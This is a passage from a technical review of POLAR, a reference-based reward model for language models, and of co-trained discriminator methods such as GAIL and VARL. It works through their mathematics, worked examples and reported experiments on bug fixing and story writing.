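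The equation and the appendix also differ on the negative pair. The equation pairs the best response with the worst, while the appendix pairs the second-best with the worst, which would make the loss −log σ( r(p, A, B) − r(p, B, C) ). The two scores would then use different references. A dull story and an unsuitable one might closely resemble each other, but training would still push their score down because both fall short of the best.

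The released code, in InternLM's public *POLAR* repository, fits the equation better. (InternLM is the laboratory's family of language models.) Each fine-tuning example has a prompt, one reference, a chosen response and a rejected response, so both scores use the same reference. The technical report for one of the laboratory's later models also describes the data as preference pairs with references. The appendix wording may therefore be a mistake, though neither source shows conclusively where the responses came from.

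### Scoring a response during reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, the discriminator stays fixed and is used to train other models. Dou and colleagues call this reinforcement fine-tuning. It starts from a dataset in which every prompt has a reference, and they built theirs without human annotation.

At each step, the current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Dou and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses. The training software combines each response with its prompt and the stored reference, and the discriminator gives the combined text a single score. PPO then makes the response more likely if the score is higher than the reward expected for that prompt, and less likely if it is lower. The updated policy writes the next batch of responses, but the references and the discriminator stay the same.

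Two published sets of POLAR-7B scores show how much the reference matters. Both are for answers to the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The paper's reference is the single sentence "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." The reference in InternLM's repository begins with that sentence, then spells the word letter by letter and repeats the answer. The candidate answers are the same in both sets, except that numbers in the longer ones are written as words in the repository.

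| Candidate | Score with the short reference | Score with the long reference |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, answer 3 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 2 | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| One sentence, answer 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 2 | −10.94 | −8.47 |

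In both columns, the two fully correct responses score higher than the four that contain an error, but which of the two scores higher depends on the reference. The one-sentence answer gets the top score with the short reference, which it matches exactly. With the long reference, it scores more than 7 points lower, well behind the response that shows its counting and only 0.4 points ahead of a response that counts two and answers three.

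A policy would therefore learn to answer briefly from short references and to show its working from long ones. This is intended, because the reward is for resembling a target. Whoever chooses the references is choosing a style along with the correct answers, possibly without meaning to.

Like any Bradley-Terry score, the reward means little by itself. A copy of the reference scores 0.69 in the paper's example, 0.05 in the repository's version of it and −0.57 in another repository example, where the answer is "Beijing." If a policy's usual response to the strawberry question scored −9, PPO would increase the probability of a response that scored −6.48.

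Dou and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a developer can sometimes use a reference from a different prompt whose solution has a similar structure, and the reward model can still give correct responses higher rewards. They plan to evaluate this systematically. If the result holds, one worked solution could serve as the reference for many similar problems.

### Releases and adoption

Dou and colleagues presented POLAR at NeurIPS 2025. InternLM has released the model in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Each size comes as a base version, which is only pre-trained, and a fine-tuned version that is ready to use. The model card for *POLAR-7B-Base* recommends the base version to developers who want to fine-tune it on their own preferences. The repository also has code for using POLAR with VERL, a reinforcement-learning package, which the repository's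 maintainers announced in September 2025. The repository lists no newer or larger POLAR model, although Dou and colleagues had said they planned to train one.

The clearest documented use of POLAR is in a large model from the same laboratory. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes this model, which handles scientific text and images and was trained by reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 tasks at once. Verifiers supplied the reward for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles, and POLAR-7B supplied the main reward for open-ended conversation. Much as in the POLAR paper, a strong model picked at random for each prompt wrote the reference answer.

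Intern-S1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the developers sent POLAR only the answer that a user would read, so the reasoning did not have to match the reference. They also used a training algorithm other than PPO, in which the model wrote eight responses to each prompt. Training imitated the responses with a positive advantage, meaning those that did better than a baseline, and discouraged the rest. For the imitated responses, the POLAR score mainly determined whether they beat the baseline, so its lack of a fixed scale mattered less than it would if training used the size of every score.

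This shows that POLAR can work as one part of a large training run. It is less informative about how good the reward is, because the experiments that accompany the training recipe compare ways of filtering data and keeping the model's outputs varied, but do not compare POLAR with another reward model.

A year later, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) outlines a different training procedure for the laboratory's next generation of models. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and separate training on tasks that involve tools. Distillation then combines the resulting models into one. The outline has no separate stage for open-ended human preferences, where Intern-S1 used POLAR, but the laboratory may still have used POLAR as part of another stage.

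*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses POLAR to help train one model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and another to write authors' rebuttals. The POLAR term rewards agreement with a reference review or rebuttal, while separate terms reward correct formatting, proper use of search tools and avoiding invented citations. The formatting and tool rewards levelled off within about 100 training steps. The POLAR reward rose slowly and was still rising at the end, which suggests that matching a good review is harder to learn than matching a citation format. The rise doesn't show that the reviews improved by any outside standard, because the POLAR score was part of what training maximised. The project's names follow the laboratory's Intern series, so it's doubtful that the project counts as independent adoption of POLAR.

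## What the score measures, and whether it is a distance

POLAR's pre-training loss depends only on the gap between two scores, but there is still a best way to assign the scores, and deriving it shows what the discriminator estimates before fine-tuning on human rankings. The loss is contrastive, meaning it trains a model to pick the item that belongs with a given context from a set that also contains random items. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) derived the best solution for such losses in work on speech, images and text, and it applies to policies almost unchanged.

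### The ideal score

For a given prompt, one policy is drawn uniformly at random from a pool of K policies and writes both the reference a and the positive. Assume for now that a second, independent draw from the whole pool picks the policy that writes the negative. Let p(c|a) be the probability that whichever policy wrote a would write c as its next response to the prompt. Let m(c) be the probability that a random policy from the pool would write c, the average of the K policies' probabilities.

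Now give the discriminator the reference and two other texts, c₁ and c₂, of which one is the positive and one the negative. The probability of getting c₁ as the positive and c₂ as the negative is p(c₁|a) · m(c₂), and the probability of the reverse is p(c₂|a) · m(c₁). The chance that c₁ is the positive is therefore

p(c₁|a) · m(c₂) / [ p(c₁|a) · m(c₂) + p(c₂|a) · m(c₁) ]

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's own estimate of this chance, σ( r(a, c₁) − r(a, c₂) ), is right for every pair. That happens when

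r(a, c) = log( p(c|a) / m(c) ) + k(a)

The offset k(a) can be any number that depends only on the prompt and the reference, because it cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same form, including the offset. The log ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and it is positive when the candidate is more likely given the reference than it would be from a random member of the pool. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the ratio does not depend on the number of negatives, so POLAR's single negative is enough.

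To estimate p(c|a), the discriminator has to infer, at least implicitly, which policy wrote the reference a. This is because p(c|a) is the sum of wᵢ(a) · πᵢ(c) over the policies in the pool, where wᵢ(a) is the probability that policy i wrote a. *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) proves the matching formula for documents with hidden topics. Its positive pairs are two halves of one document, and its negative pairs are halves of two different documents. The proof requires the two halves of a document to be independent once the topic is known. POLAR's data meet this condition, with policies in place of topics, because a policy samples its two continuations of a prefix separately.

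When all K policies are equally likely, the ratio simplifies further:

p(c|a) / m(c) = K · Σ wᵢ(a) · wᵢ(c)

Suppose one person guesses which policy wrote the reference and another guesses which wrote the candidate. Each picks a policy at random, with probability equal to the chance that it wrote the text. The sum is the chance that they pick the same policy. The ideal score therefore depends only on what each text reveals about which policy wrote it. A brilliant response and a poor one get the same score if they provide the same evidence for each policy in the pool.

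POLAR's sampling differs slightly, because the second policy is never the same as the first. If the draws are uniform over 184 policies, an independent draw would pick the same policy one time in 184, so the formula is usually a close approximation. It is less accurate for a text that only one policy would write. With independent draws, the log ratio cannot exceed log 184, or about 5.2, but POLAR's rule sets no such limit.

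### Three answers and two policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Policy A gives them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and policy B with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Negatives come from an equal mixture of the two, so their probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45.

If the reference is answer 1, policy A wrote it with probability 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. The author would then give answer 1 again with probability 8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.1, which is 0.722. The ideal score for answer 1 is log(0.722/0.45), or 0.47. The same calculation for every combination, with the offset set to zero, gives:

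| Reference | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 | Score of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | −0.93 | 0 | 0.47 |

Both policies give answer 2 equally often, so it provides no evidence about which policy produced it. When answer 2 is the reference, every candidate gets the same score, including an exact copy of answer 2.

If a reference from A were enough to identify A as its source with certainty, the three answers would score log(π_A/m), which is 0.58, 0 and −1.50 respectively. This is the density-ratio reward with the pool's average in place of the initial policy. Training on it with β = 1, starting from the pool's average, would produce exactly A. In practice, training starts from one particular model, and a single reference leaves some doubt about which policy wrote it.

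More references reduce that doubt. If the same author gave answer 1 twice, the probability that the author is A would rise from 89% to 98%. Tosh and colleagues show that the ideal ratios between a document and enough well-chosen "landmark" documents determine the probability of every topic. This requires at least as many landmarks as topics, which for POLAR's pool would mean at least 184 references for each prompt.

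### Why the average score is not a distance

Dou and colleagues propose that POLAR's average score measures the difference between two policies. To do so, it would have to behave like a distance, which is zero between a thing and itself and positive between different things. Because a higher score means a smaller difference, no policy should score higher against the target's references than the target itself does.

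The three-answer example breaks this requirement. When A supplies the references, answer 1 earns 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.29 on average. Answer 2 earns 0 and answer 3 earns −0.70. The average for a whole policy depends on how often it gives each answer:

| Policy | Average score against references from A |
|---|---|
| Always gives answer 1 | 0.29 |
| A itself | 0.16 |
| Always gives answer 2 | 0 |
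| B | −0.53 |

A policy that always gives answer 1 scores higher for closeness to A than A itself does. Policy A loses points the 20% of the time it gives another answer, even though those answers are part of its behaviour.

Changing the numbers in the table of scores would not remove the problem in general. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its responses, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best single response. Korbak and colleagues use the same fact to explain why unpenalised reinforcement learning collapses onto one response. A KL divergence from the target behaves differently because it contains the logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to each response, which changes as the policy does. The KL penalty in POLAR's training slows the collapse, but the end point then depends on β and the initial policy, as in the overshooting example.

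The offset is a separate obstacle. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that a loss which only ranks a positive against negatives determines the density ratio only up to an unknown factor. They conclude that putting the learned ratio into the formula for a divergence can't be relied on to give the right value. In POLAR, adding 5 to every score against one reference would leave the loss unchanged but raise the average score.

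They also propose a remedy called an anchor. Some training examples contain no positive, and the model has to estimate the probability of that case along with the others. This fixes the zero point, so the learned ratio estimates the true one. The anchor made their estimates of mutual information more accurate, but it did not improve how well the learned representations worked on other tasks.

An anchor would help a developer compare scores across references. It would not change which policy is best, because the offset is the same for every candidate scored against a given reference. The policy that always gives answer 1 would still beat A, because the figures of 0.29 and 0.16 are already based on an offset of zero.

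Unlike the average score, the pre-training loss corresponds to a divergence. Ryu and colleagues show that the lowest achievable loss gives a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the positives differ from the negatives. It understates the KL divergence, especially with few negatives. They calculate that when the KL divergence is 2 bits, the loss gives at most 1.93 bits with 63 negatives and 1.19 bits with three. POLAR uses one negative, for which their formula gives 0.68 bits.

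The scaling fit in the previous section gives a loss of about 0.37 for a discriminator with 1 billion parameters. This implies a divergence of at least 0.47 bits, where the maximum is 1. The divergence measures how distinguishable the pool's policies are on average, so a developer could not use it to track one policy's progress towards its target.

### POLAR's published scores

The published examples come from POLAR-7B, which InternLM lists as a fine-tuned model. Its scores therefore reflect both how much two responses seem to come from the same policy and what the discriminator learned from human rankings, so the ideal formula no longer describes them exactly.

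In the strawberry example with the short reference, an exact copy scores 0.690. Dou and colleagues also scored a reworded version, "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's", which gets −1.341, about 2 points lower. Changing only the digit in the copy from 3 to 2 lowers the score by about 10 points, and the reworded sentence with the wrong digit gets −9.929. A measure based on shared wording would rank the copy with the wrong digit above the correct rewording, because that copy has far more text in common with the reference.

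The reworded answer also scores about 5 points above the correct response that counts the letters one by one. That is more than the 3.1 points the counting response loses if only its final answer changes from 3 to 2.

InternLM gives a simpler example, in which the reference answer to a question about China's capital is "Beijing." A copy of the reference scores −0.57 and "Shanghai." scores −11.03. Authorship probably can't explain a gap this large. Suppose half the policies in a pool always answer Beijing, and the other half answer Shanghai 1% of the time and Beijing otherwise. A correct reference is then almost as likely to come from one half as the other, and the ideal pre-training score for Shanghai is only about 0.005 below the score for Beijing. The fine-tuning data are a more likely source of the gap, since annotators would normally rank a wrong answer last. Counting the letters in "strawberry"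 is harder for language models, so a correct answer there may be better evidence of which policy wrote it.

Dou and colleagues set the open-ended task of summarising the first *Dune* novel in one short, witty sentence. The reference answer is a joke that describes life as a beach without the ocean but with spice, giant sandworms and deadly politics.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.467 |
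| Original joke comparing the plot to *Game of Thrones* | −6.918 |
| Copy with magic and dark wizards in place of spice and giant sandworms | −7.711 |
| Witty summary that is too long | −8.429 |
| Short summary with no wit | −8.648 |
| Short, witty summary that draws on several of the books | −10.359 |

The false copy changes only three of the reference's seventeen words, yet it scores below a sentence that shares almost none of them. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that POLAR's score depends on several criteria and not only on similarity of meaning. The ranking suits someone who wants a response that follows the instructions and gets the book right. But the original joke scores only 0.8 points above the false copy and 7.4 points below an exact copy, so the discriminator scores a reproduction of the reference much higher than an equally good alternative.

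The developers chose these few examples, so the examples show what the model can do but not how often it does it. In these examples, the score also does not behave like a distance. The distance between a text and its exact copy is always zero, but POLAR's scores for exact copies vary from one example to another.

### Embedding similarity

Developers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings by the angle between them, so an exact copy of a text always gets the highest possible similarity, whether or not other policies would have written the same text. The ideal discriminator's score, by contrast, depends on how the whole pool of policies answers. If every policy answers a greeting with the same sentence, two such replies get the highest embedding similarity, but the match gives a discriminator no evidence that they came from the same policy.

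Dou and colleagues compared how well OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and POLAR-1.8B predict human rankings of responses to the same prompt. Each method used the top-ranked response as the reference and was correct if it scored the second-ranked response above the third. On average, the embedding model was correct 65.5% of the time and POLAR 74.0%. The gap was widest in question answering (57.1% against 80.3%) and instruction following (50.0% against 73.1%). The embedding model did better on reasoning, by 77.8% to 69.2%, but POLAR's figure equals 9 out of 13, so that category may contain very few questions.

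Dou and colleagues attribute the advantage to POLAR's comparison of policies rather than surface similarity between responses. Their results suggest that it may instead come from fine-tuning on human rankings, which the embedding model did not have. Before that fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model averaged 66.3%, less than a point above the embedding model. On this test, learning to recognise policies was by itself little better than a general measure of similarity, though it may have made the later fine-tuning more effective.

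### Identifying which model wrote a text

The ideal score is built from guesses about which model wrote a text, so research on identifying authorship shows which cues a discriminator could use. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned text-embedding models to tell which of five systems had written a response: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. The classifier was right on 97.1% of new examples, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the evidence was in how often each system used particular words. The patterns remained after another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, so Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence is in the content too.

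Closely related models are harder to tell apart. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple classifier given the embedding of a single output identified the model's family, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, with 80.4% accuracy, but the individual model with only 49.6%. Some of the differences were in subject matter. DeepSeek models produced almost no creative writing, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Such differences are less useful for telling policies apart in POLAR's pre-training, where both policies continue the same prefix.

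*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) investigates where such patterns come from. It first tests whether a classifier can distinguish the outputs of public models, then trains new models from scratch while gradually removing differences in size and training configuration. Training data are an obvious source, since a language model learns the distribution of its training text. If a difference in data gives one model a distinctive vocabulary and makes another more accurate, both effects help a classifier identify which model produced a text.

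What a contrastive model learns also depends on how the negatives differ from the positives. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to match a stretch of speech with its continuation, then tested simple classifiers on its internal state. One classifier identified which of 251 people was speaking with 97.4% accuracy. Another identified which of 41 speech sounds was present with 64.6% accuracy when the negatives came from other recordings by the same speaker. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% when they came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, probably because the network could reject many of those negatives by voice alone. A POLAR negative has the same prefix as the positive but always comes from a different model, so the model's writing style may be a similarly easy cue.

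Unlike a source classifier, POLAR also has to score texts by models outside its pool, so it must rely on cues that carry over to them. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) summarises studies in which stylistic fingerprints persisted across model families and ways of prompting. This is encouraging, but it also means a candidate could score higher or lower because of habits that have little to do with its quality.

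### Testing whether two policies are the same

A more direct way to compare policies is to collect many responses from each and test statistically whether they could come from one distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) develops such tests for customers who buy access to a language model through an API and want to know whether the provider is serving the advertised model. An auditor samples the same number of prompts and responses from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then tests the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal.

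The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities. For policies P and Q, its squared value is

similarity(P, P) + similarity(Q, Q) − 2 · similarity(P, Q)

Each term is the average similarity of two independently sampled responses. According to *DiFR* (2025), which compares methods for checking a model provider's outputs, the similarity in this test is based on the number of positions where the two responses have the same character or token.

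In the three-answer example, two responses have a similarity of 1 if they are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Two responses from A match 66% of the time, while a response from a policy that always gives answer 1 matches one from A 80% of the time. By average similarity, that policy is again closer to A than A is to itself. But the squared discrepancy also includes each policy's average similarity to itself, which is 1 for the policy that always gives answer 1. Its squared discrepancy from A is therefore 1 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.80, or 0.06, while the discrepancy between A and itself is zero.

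POLAR's reward corresponds only to the similarity between the policy and the target. It omits the target's similarity to itself, which doesn't change during training and so has no effect on which policy is best. It also omits the policy's similarity to itself, which does change and would penalise a policy that kept giving the same response. POLAR relies on the KL penalty to preserve variety instead. Adding the missing terms would not necessarily make POLAR's score a distance, because MMD also requires the similarity measure to meet mathematical conditions that a learned score may not satisfy.

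Tests of this kind need many samples. If a policy always gives answer 1, the probability of A doing the same falls below 5% only after 14 responses. Separating A from a policy that gives answer 1 70% of the time would take roughly a hundred responses at the usual error rates. *DiFR* also describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which draws one response to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The test requires access to the copy's probabilities, which it uses to rank the API's output. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

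Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, so a test that gives one verdict on hundreds of samples cannot simply replace the discriminator. POLAR can score a single pair because it was trained on text from 184 policies, which lets it estimate what one reference implies about the policy that wrote it. The comparison uses the average of that pool, which stays fixed while the policy in training changes. A discriminator that compares the target with the policy's own responses has to be updated as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the policy from its target.

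## Discriminators that are retrained as the policy changes

Refitting a discriminator on the policy's newest responses during training can stop it from rewarding outdated cues. A discriminator updated this way is co-trained, while one that stays the same as policies train against it, such as POLAR, is frozen. A co-trained discriminator compares the target with the current policy, so the average reward can peak exactly at the target, whereas POLAR's average score does not peak there.

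### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Co-trained discriminators come from research on robotics and control, where researchers call the target policy the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to train a policy from examples of expert behaviour, with no reward signal and no chance to question the expert. The established method was to infer the expert's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, then train a policy on it. Ho and Ermon considered this indirect and potentially slow, so they proposed GAIL, which learns the policy directly.

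Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, break GAIL and its successors into three steps, which repeat until training ends:

1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on these trajectories and the expert's, and estimates how likely each piece of behaviour is to have come from the expert.
3. The policy receives a reward based on that estimate, and reinforcement learning updates it.

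GAIL resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces data such as images and a classifier is trained to distinguish them from real ones, except that the policy replaces the generator. An image generator can learn from gradients that pass from the classifier back through the image. Text consists of sampled tokens, which block those gradients, so a language model needs reinforcement learning instead.

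*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* explains that applying GAIL directly would therefore give a reward for every token. The paper's own method, PARED, gives one reward for the whole response.

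GAIL's objective also includes a bonus for randomness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes GAIL as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures minus λ times the policy's entropy. If λ is above zero, the best policy is somewhat more random than the expert.

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count it as an example because GAIL does not recover the expert's reward function. If training succeeds, the ideal discriminator eventually gives every response a probability of one half, so a developer could not use it to train a second policy. POLAR, by contrast, can be used in many training runs.

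### Why the reward peaks at a match

Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of responses from the target policy π* and the current policy π. It outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a response came from the target. Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the true source. Apart from a constant factor, a response τ contributes

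π*(τ|x) · log D + π(τ|x) · log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression with respect to D is π*/D − π/(1 − D). It falls steadily as D rises, so the expression is highest where the slope is zero:

D = π*(τ|x) / ( π*(τ|x) + π(τ|x) )

This is the earlier formula with the current policy in place of the initial one. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is again the log density ratio, now log(π*/π), and its average over the policy's own responses is

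Σ π(τ|x) · log( π*(τ|x) / π(τ|x) ) = −KL( π ‖ π* )

The average reward is therefore at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the target. The mathematical argument for POLAR did not include this divergence between the current policy and the target.

The two-answer example shows how retraining the discriminator differs from using a frozen reward. The target gives answer A 80% of the time, and the policy starts at 50%. In the table, the co-trained discriminator is ideal at every point, while the frozen one stays as it was when the policy gave A 50% of the time.

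| Policy's share of A | Co-trained reward for A | Co-trained reward for B | Average co-trained reward | Average frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 65% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 95% | −0.17 | 1.39 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

When the policy produces A 95% of the time, the frozen discriminator still gives A the higher reward. The co-trained discriminator gives A a small negative reward and B a large positive one, which pushes the policy back towards the target.

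Between refits, the co-trained reward is also a fixed number for each answer, so a policy at 50% that fully maximised it would switch to A every time. The method therefore depends on small steps and frequent refits. For the log-ratio reward, the direction that raises the average reward fastest while the discriminator is held fixed also lowers KL(π ‖ π*) fastest.

A developer who uses this reward doesn't need a KL penalty to make the policy stop at the target. A penalty actually holds it short, since the best policy then satisfies, up to a constant for each prompt,

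log π = ( log π* + β log π₀ ) / (1 + β)

With β = 1, the policy in the example would stop at 67% A, whereas a policy trained on the frozen log-ratio reward would reach the target. Developers may still want a small penalty to keep training stable.

### How the choice of reward selects the divergence

The log ratio is one of several ways to turn D into a reward. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared four of them while designing VARL, a method that combines a co-trained discriminator with a verifier. In their analysis, each choice corresponds to a different measure of the gap between policy and target. Below, m is the average of the policy and target distributions.

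| Reward | Range | Average with an ideal discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | No limit in either direction | −KL( π ‖ π* ) |
| −log(1 − D) | Above 0, no upper limit | log 2 − KL( π ‖ m ) |
| √( D/(1 − D) ) | Above 0, no upper limit | 1 − squared Hellinger distance |
| D | Between 0 and 1 | ½ − ¼ · Vincze–Le Cam divergence |

The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is the sum over responses of (π* − π)² / (π* + π). It is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they have no responses in common. The policy's average reward under D is 0.5 when the distributions match. In the two-answer example, this average reward starts at 0.45.

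VARL uses D because it is the only one of the four functions in the table that is both bounded and never negative. A response earns g(D), where g is the chosen function, if the verifier accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average g(D) of the responses that passed. With the log ratio, the average g(D) is minus the divergence, so it is never positive. If the divergence stayed at 0.5, raising the pass rate from 20% to 60% would lower the average reward from −0.1 to −0.3, so training would favour wrong answers. Damani and colleagues also wanted a bounded reward because a few responses with enormous ratios make the updates noisy.

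Without a verifier, training with any of the four rewards can settle only when the policy matches the target, provided the discriminator is ideal and the policy is flexible enough. If some responses earned more than others, the policy could gain by shifting probability towards them, so every response must earn the same reward. All four rewards rise with π*/π, so this ratio must also be the same for every response. The probabilities under each policy sum to 1, so the ratio is 1.

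The choice of reward still affects the policy's path to the target and how it approximates the target if it can't match it. The last column of the table doesn't fully describe that path, because each policy update holds the discriminator fixed. With GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), small updates reduce the full Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of KL( π ‖ m ) and KL( π* ‖ m ). With D as the reward, they reduce KL( π* ‖ m ) rather than the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Each of these divergences is zero only when the policy matches the target.

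The rewards also emphasise different errors. GAIL's reward grows without limit for behaviour that the policy shows too rarely, but changes little with how much the policy overuses a behaviour. PARED's reward, log D, falls without limit for behaviour that the policy shows far too often, and is nearly flat for behaviour that the policy neglects.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by searching for a better function. A language model wrote new reward functions as code by combining existing ones. The researchers trained a policy from scratch with each candidate and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the expert. The best function outperformed GAIL's reward and three other established ones on simulated robots and simple video games that the search had not used. This supports the view that the shape of the reward affects training in practice, though the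 best function for robots and games may not be the best for text.

### Instability and weak signals

Each refit changes the reward while the policy is still adapting to the previous one. A policy might drop a habit once the discriminator detects it, then return to it after the discriminator has forgotten it. Damani and colleagues used several measures against this:

- The discriminator trained alone for the first 20 steps.
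- Half of the policy responses in each discriminator batch came from recent training, and the other half from a random sample of everything the policy had written so far.
- The discriminator skipped updates whenever its accuracy on the newest responses reached 80%.
- The discriminator trained only on responses that had passed the verifier, so it could not rely on obvious mistakes.

The VARL paper reports that its engineering reduced the instability without removing it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports no instability, but its discriminator is a logistic regression on eight numbers. VARL's discriminator is a second copy of the language model with an added classification layer, so it also takes much more compute to train.

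The 80% limit is meant to keep the discriminator from becoming too good at telling policy responses from target responses. Suppose every target response begins with a heading and no policy response does. The ideal D is then 0 for everything the policy writes. If the reward is D, good and bad responses all get a reward of 0, so the policy can't learn from it. If the reward is the log ratio, it is minus infinity in theory. In practice, the policy gets large negative rewards, and the differences between them may depend on chance details of how the discriminator was fitted.

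Work on robot control describes related problems. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that an expressive discriminator can overfit the expert's data and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. They add a term to the training objective to pull the policy towards expert-like actions. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that pushing a discriminator's outputs to almost exactly 0 or 1 makes a log-ratio reward unstable.

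The signal is also weak near the target, because the two policies are now so similar. If the policy gives A 79% of the time and the target gives it 80%, the ideal log-ratio rewards are only 0.01 for A and −0.05 for B. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 25,000 responses from each policy, far more than a developer would normally collect for one prompt. The discriminator's errors can easily be larger than the differences it is meant to measure. GRPO can make this worse, because its usual form divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences whether they are real or not. Damani and colleagues removed that step, following other recent work.

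A developer also can't easily tell from the discriminator's accuracy whether training has succeeded. Accuracy near 50% could mean that the policy matches the target or that the discriminator is too weak to find the remaining differences.

### Training without a verifier

Ye and colleagues apply the GAIL scheme to language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Their method, GAD, trains a student to imitate a proprietary teacher whose token probabilities are unavailable. Ordinary on-policy distillation needs those probabilities, but GAD's discriminator needs only the teacher's text, so the student can still learn from its own outputs.

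RARO, from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), uses expert demonstrations to train reasoning when the task has no verifier. A critic learns from pairs of answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and the policy trains against the critic. Damani and colleagues describe RARO's performance as strong.

In both methods, the discriminator or critic has to supply the whole reward, including any reward for correctness. VARL's experiments suggest this can be difficult. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs with the discriminator's reward alone, its edits became small like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. Edit size is easy to observe in a demonstration, while correctness is only implicit. RARO's critic may have an easier task, since it can compare the policy's answer with an expert answer to the same question.

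### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

VARL uses the discriminator only to influence how the policy reaches a correct answer. Damani and colleagues also control what the discriminator compares. A feature map reduces each response to chosen properties, and the policy learns to match the demonstrations on those properties. If the discriminator compared raw text, it could rely on length or formatting.

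The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a fix by a human programmer. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was instructed to correct the code without rewriting everything. The feature map removed the model's reasoning, so the discriminator compared only the finished programs, given the problem and the original code.

VARL raised accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%. Reinforcement learning with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but usually by rewriting the program from scratch despite the instruction. SFT on the human fixes produced small edits that often failed the tests. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones, which helps a programmer who has to review the change, although edit size is only one aspect of a good fix.

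The second task was to write stories for 25,000 Reddit prompts, with highly rated human stories as demonstrations. No program can check whether a story is good, so a language model replaced the verifier and judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. A language model also served as the feature map, describing each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in a few sentences. The discriminator received these descriptions instead of the stories.

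VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. Human stories would win half the time against each other, so the policy was still far below its demonstrations. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL did better than judge-only training on both variety and closeness to human writing, which Damani and colleagues measured on 15 features that a language model had listed in advance.

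A simpler way to preserve human style would be SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, and even the strongest left the stories less human-like than VARL's. They explain that the penalty works token by token, while style and structure are properties of the whole text. Starting from the SFT model probably contributed too. SFT had already moved the stories further from the human distribution, partly because they lost coherence and repeated themselves, and a penalty for leaving the SFT model could not reverse that.

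### A discriminator with eight features

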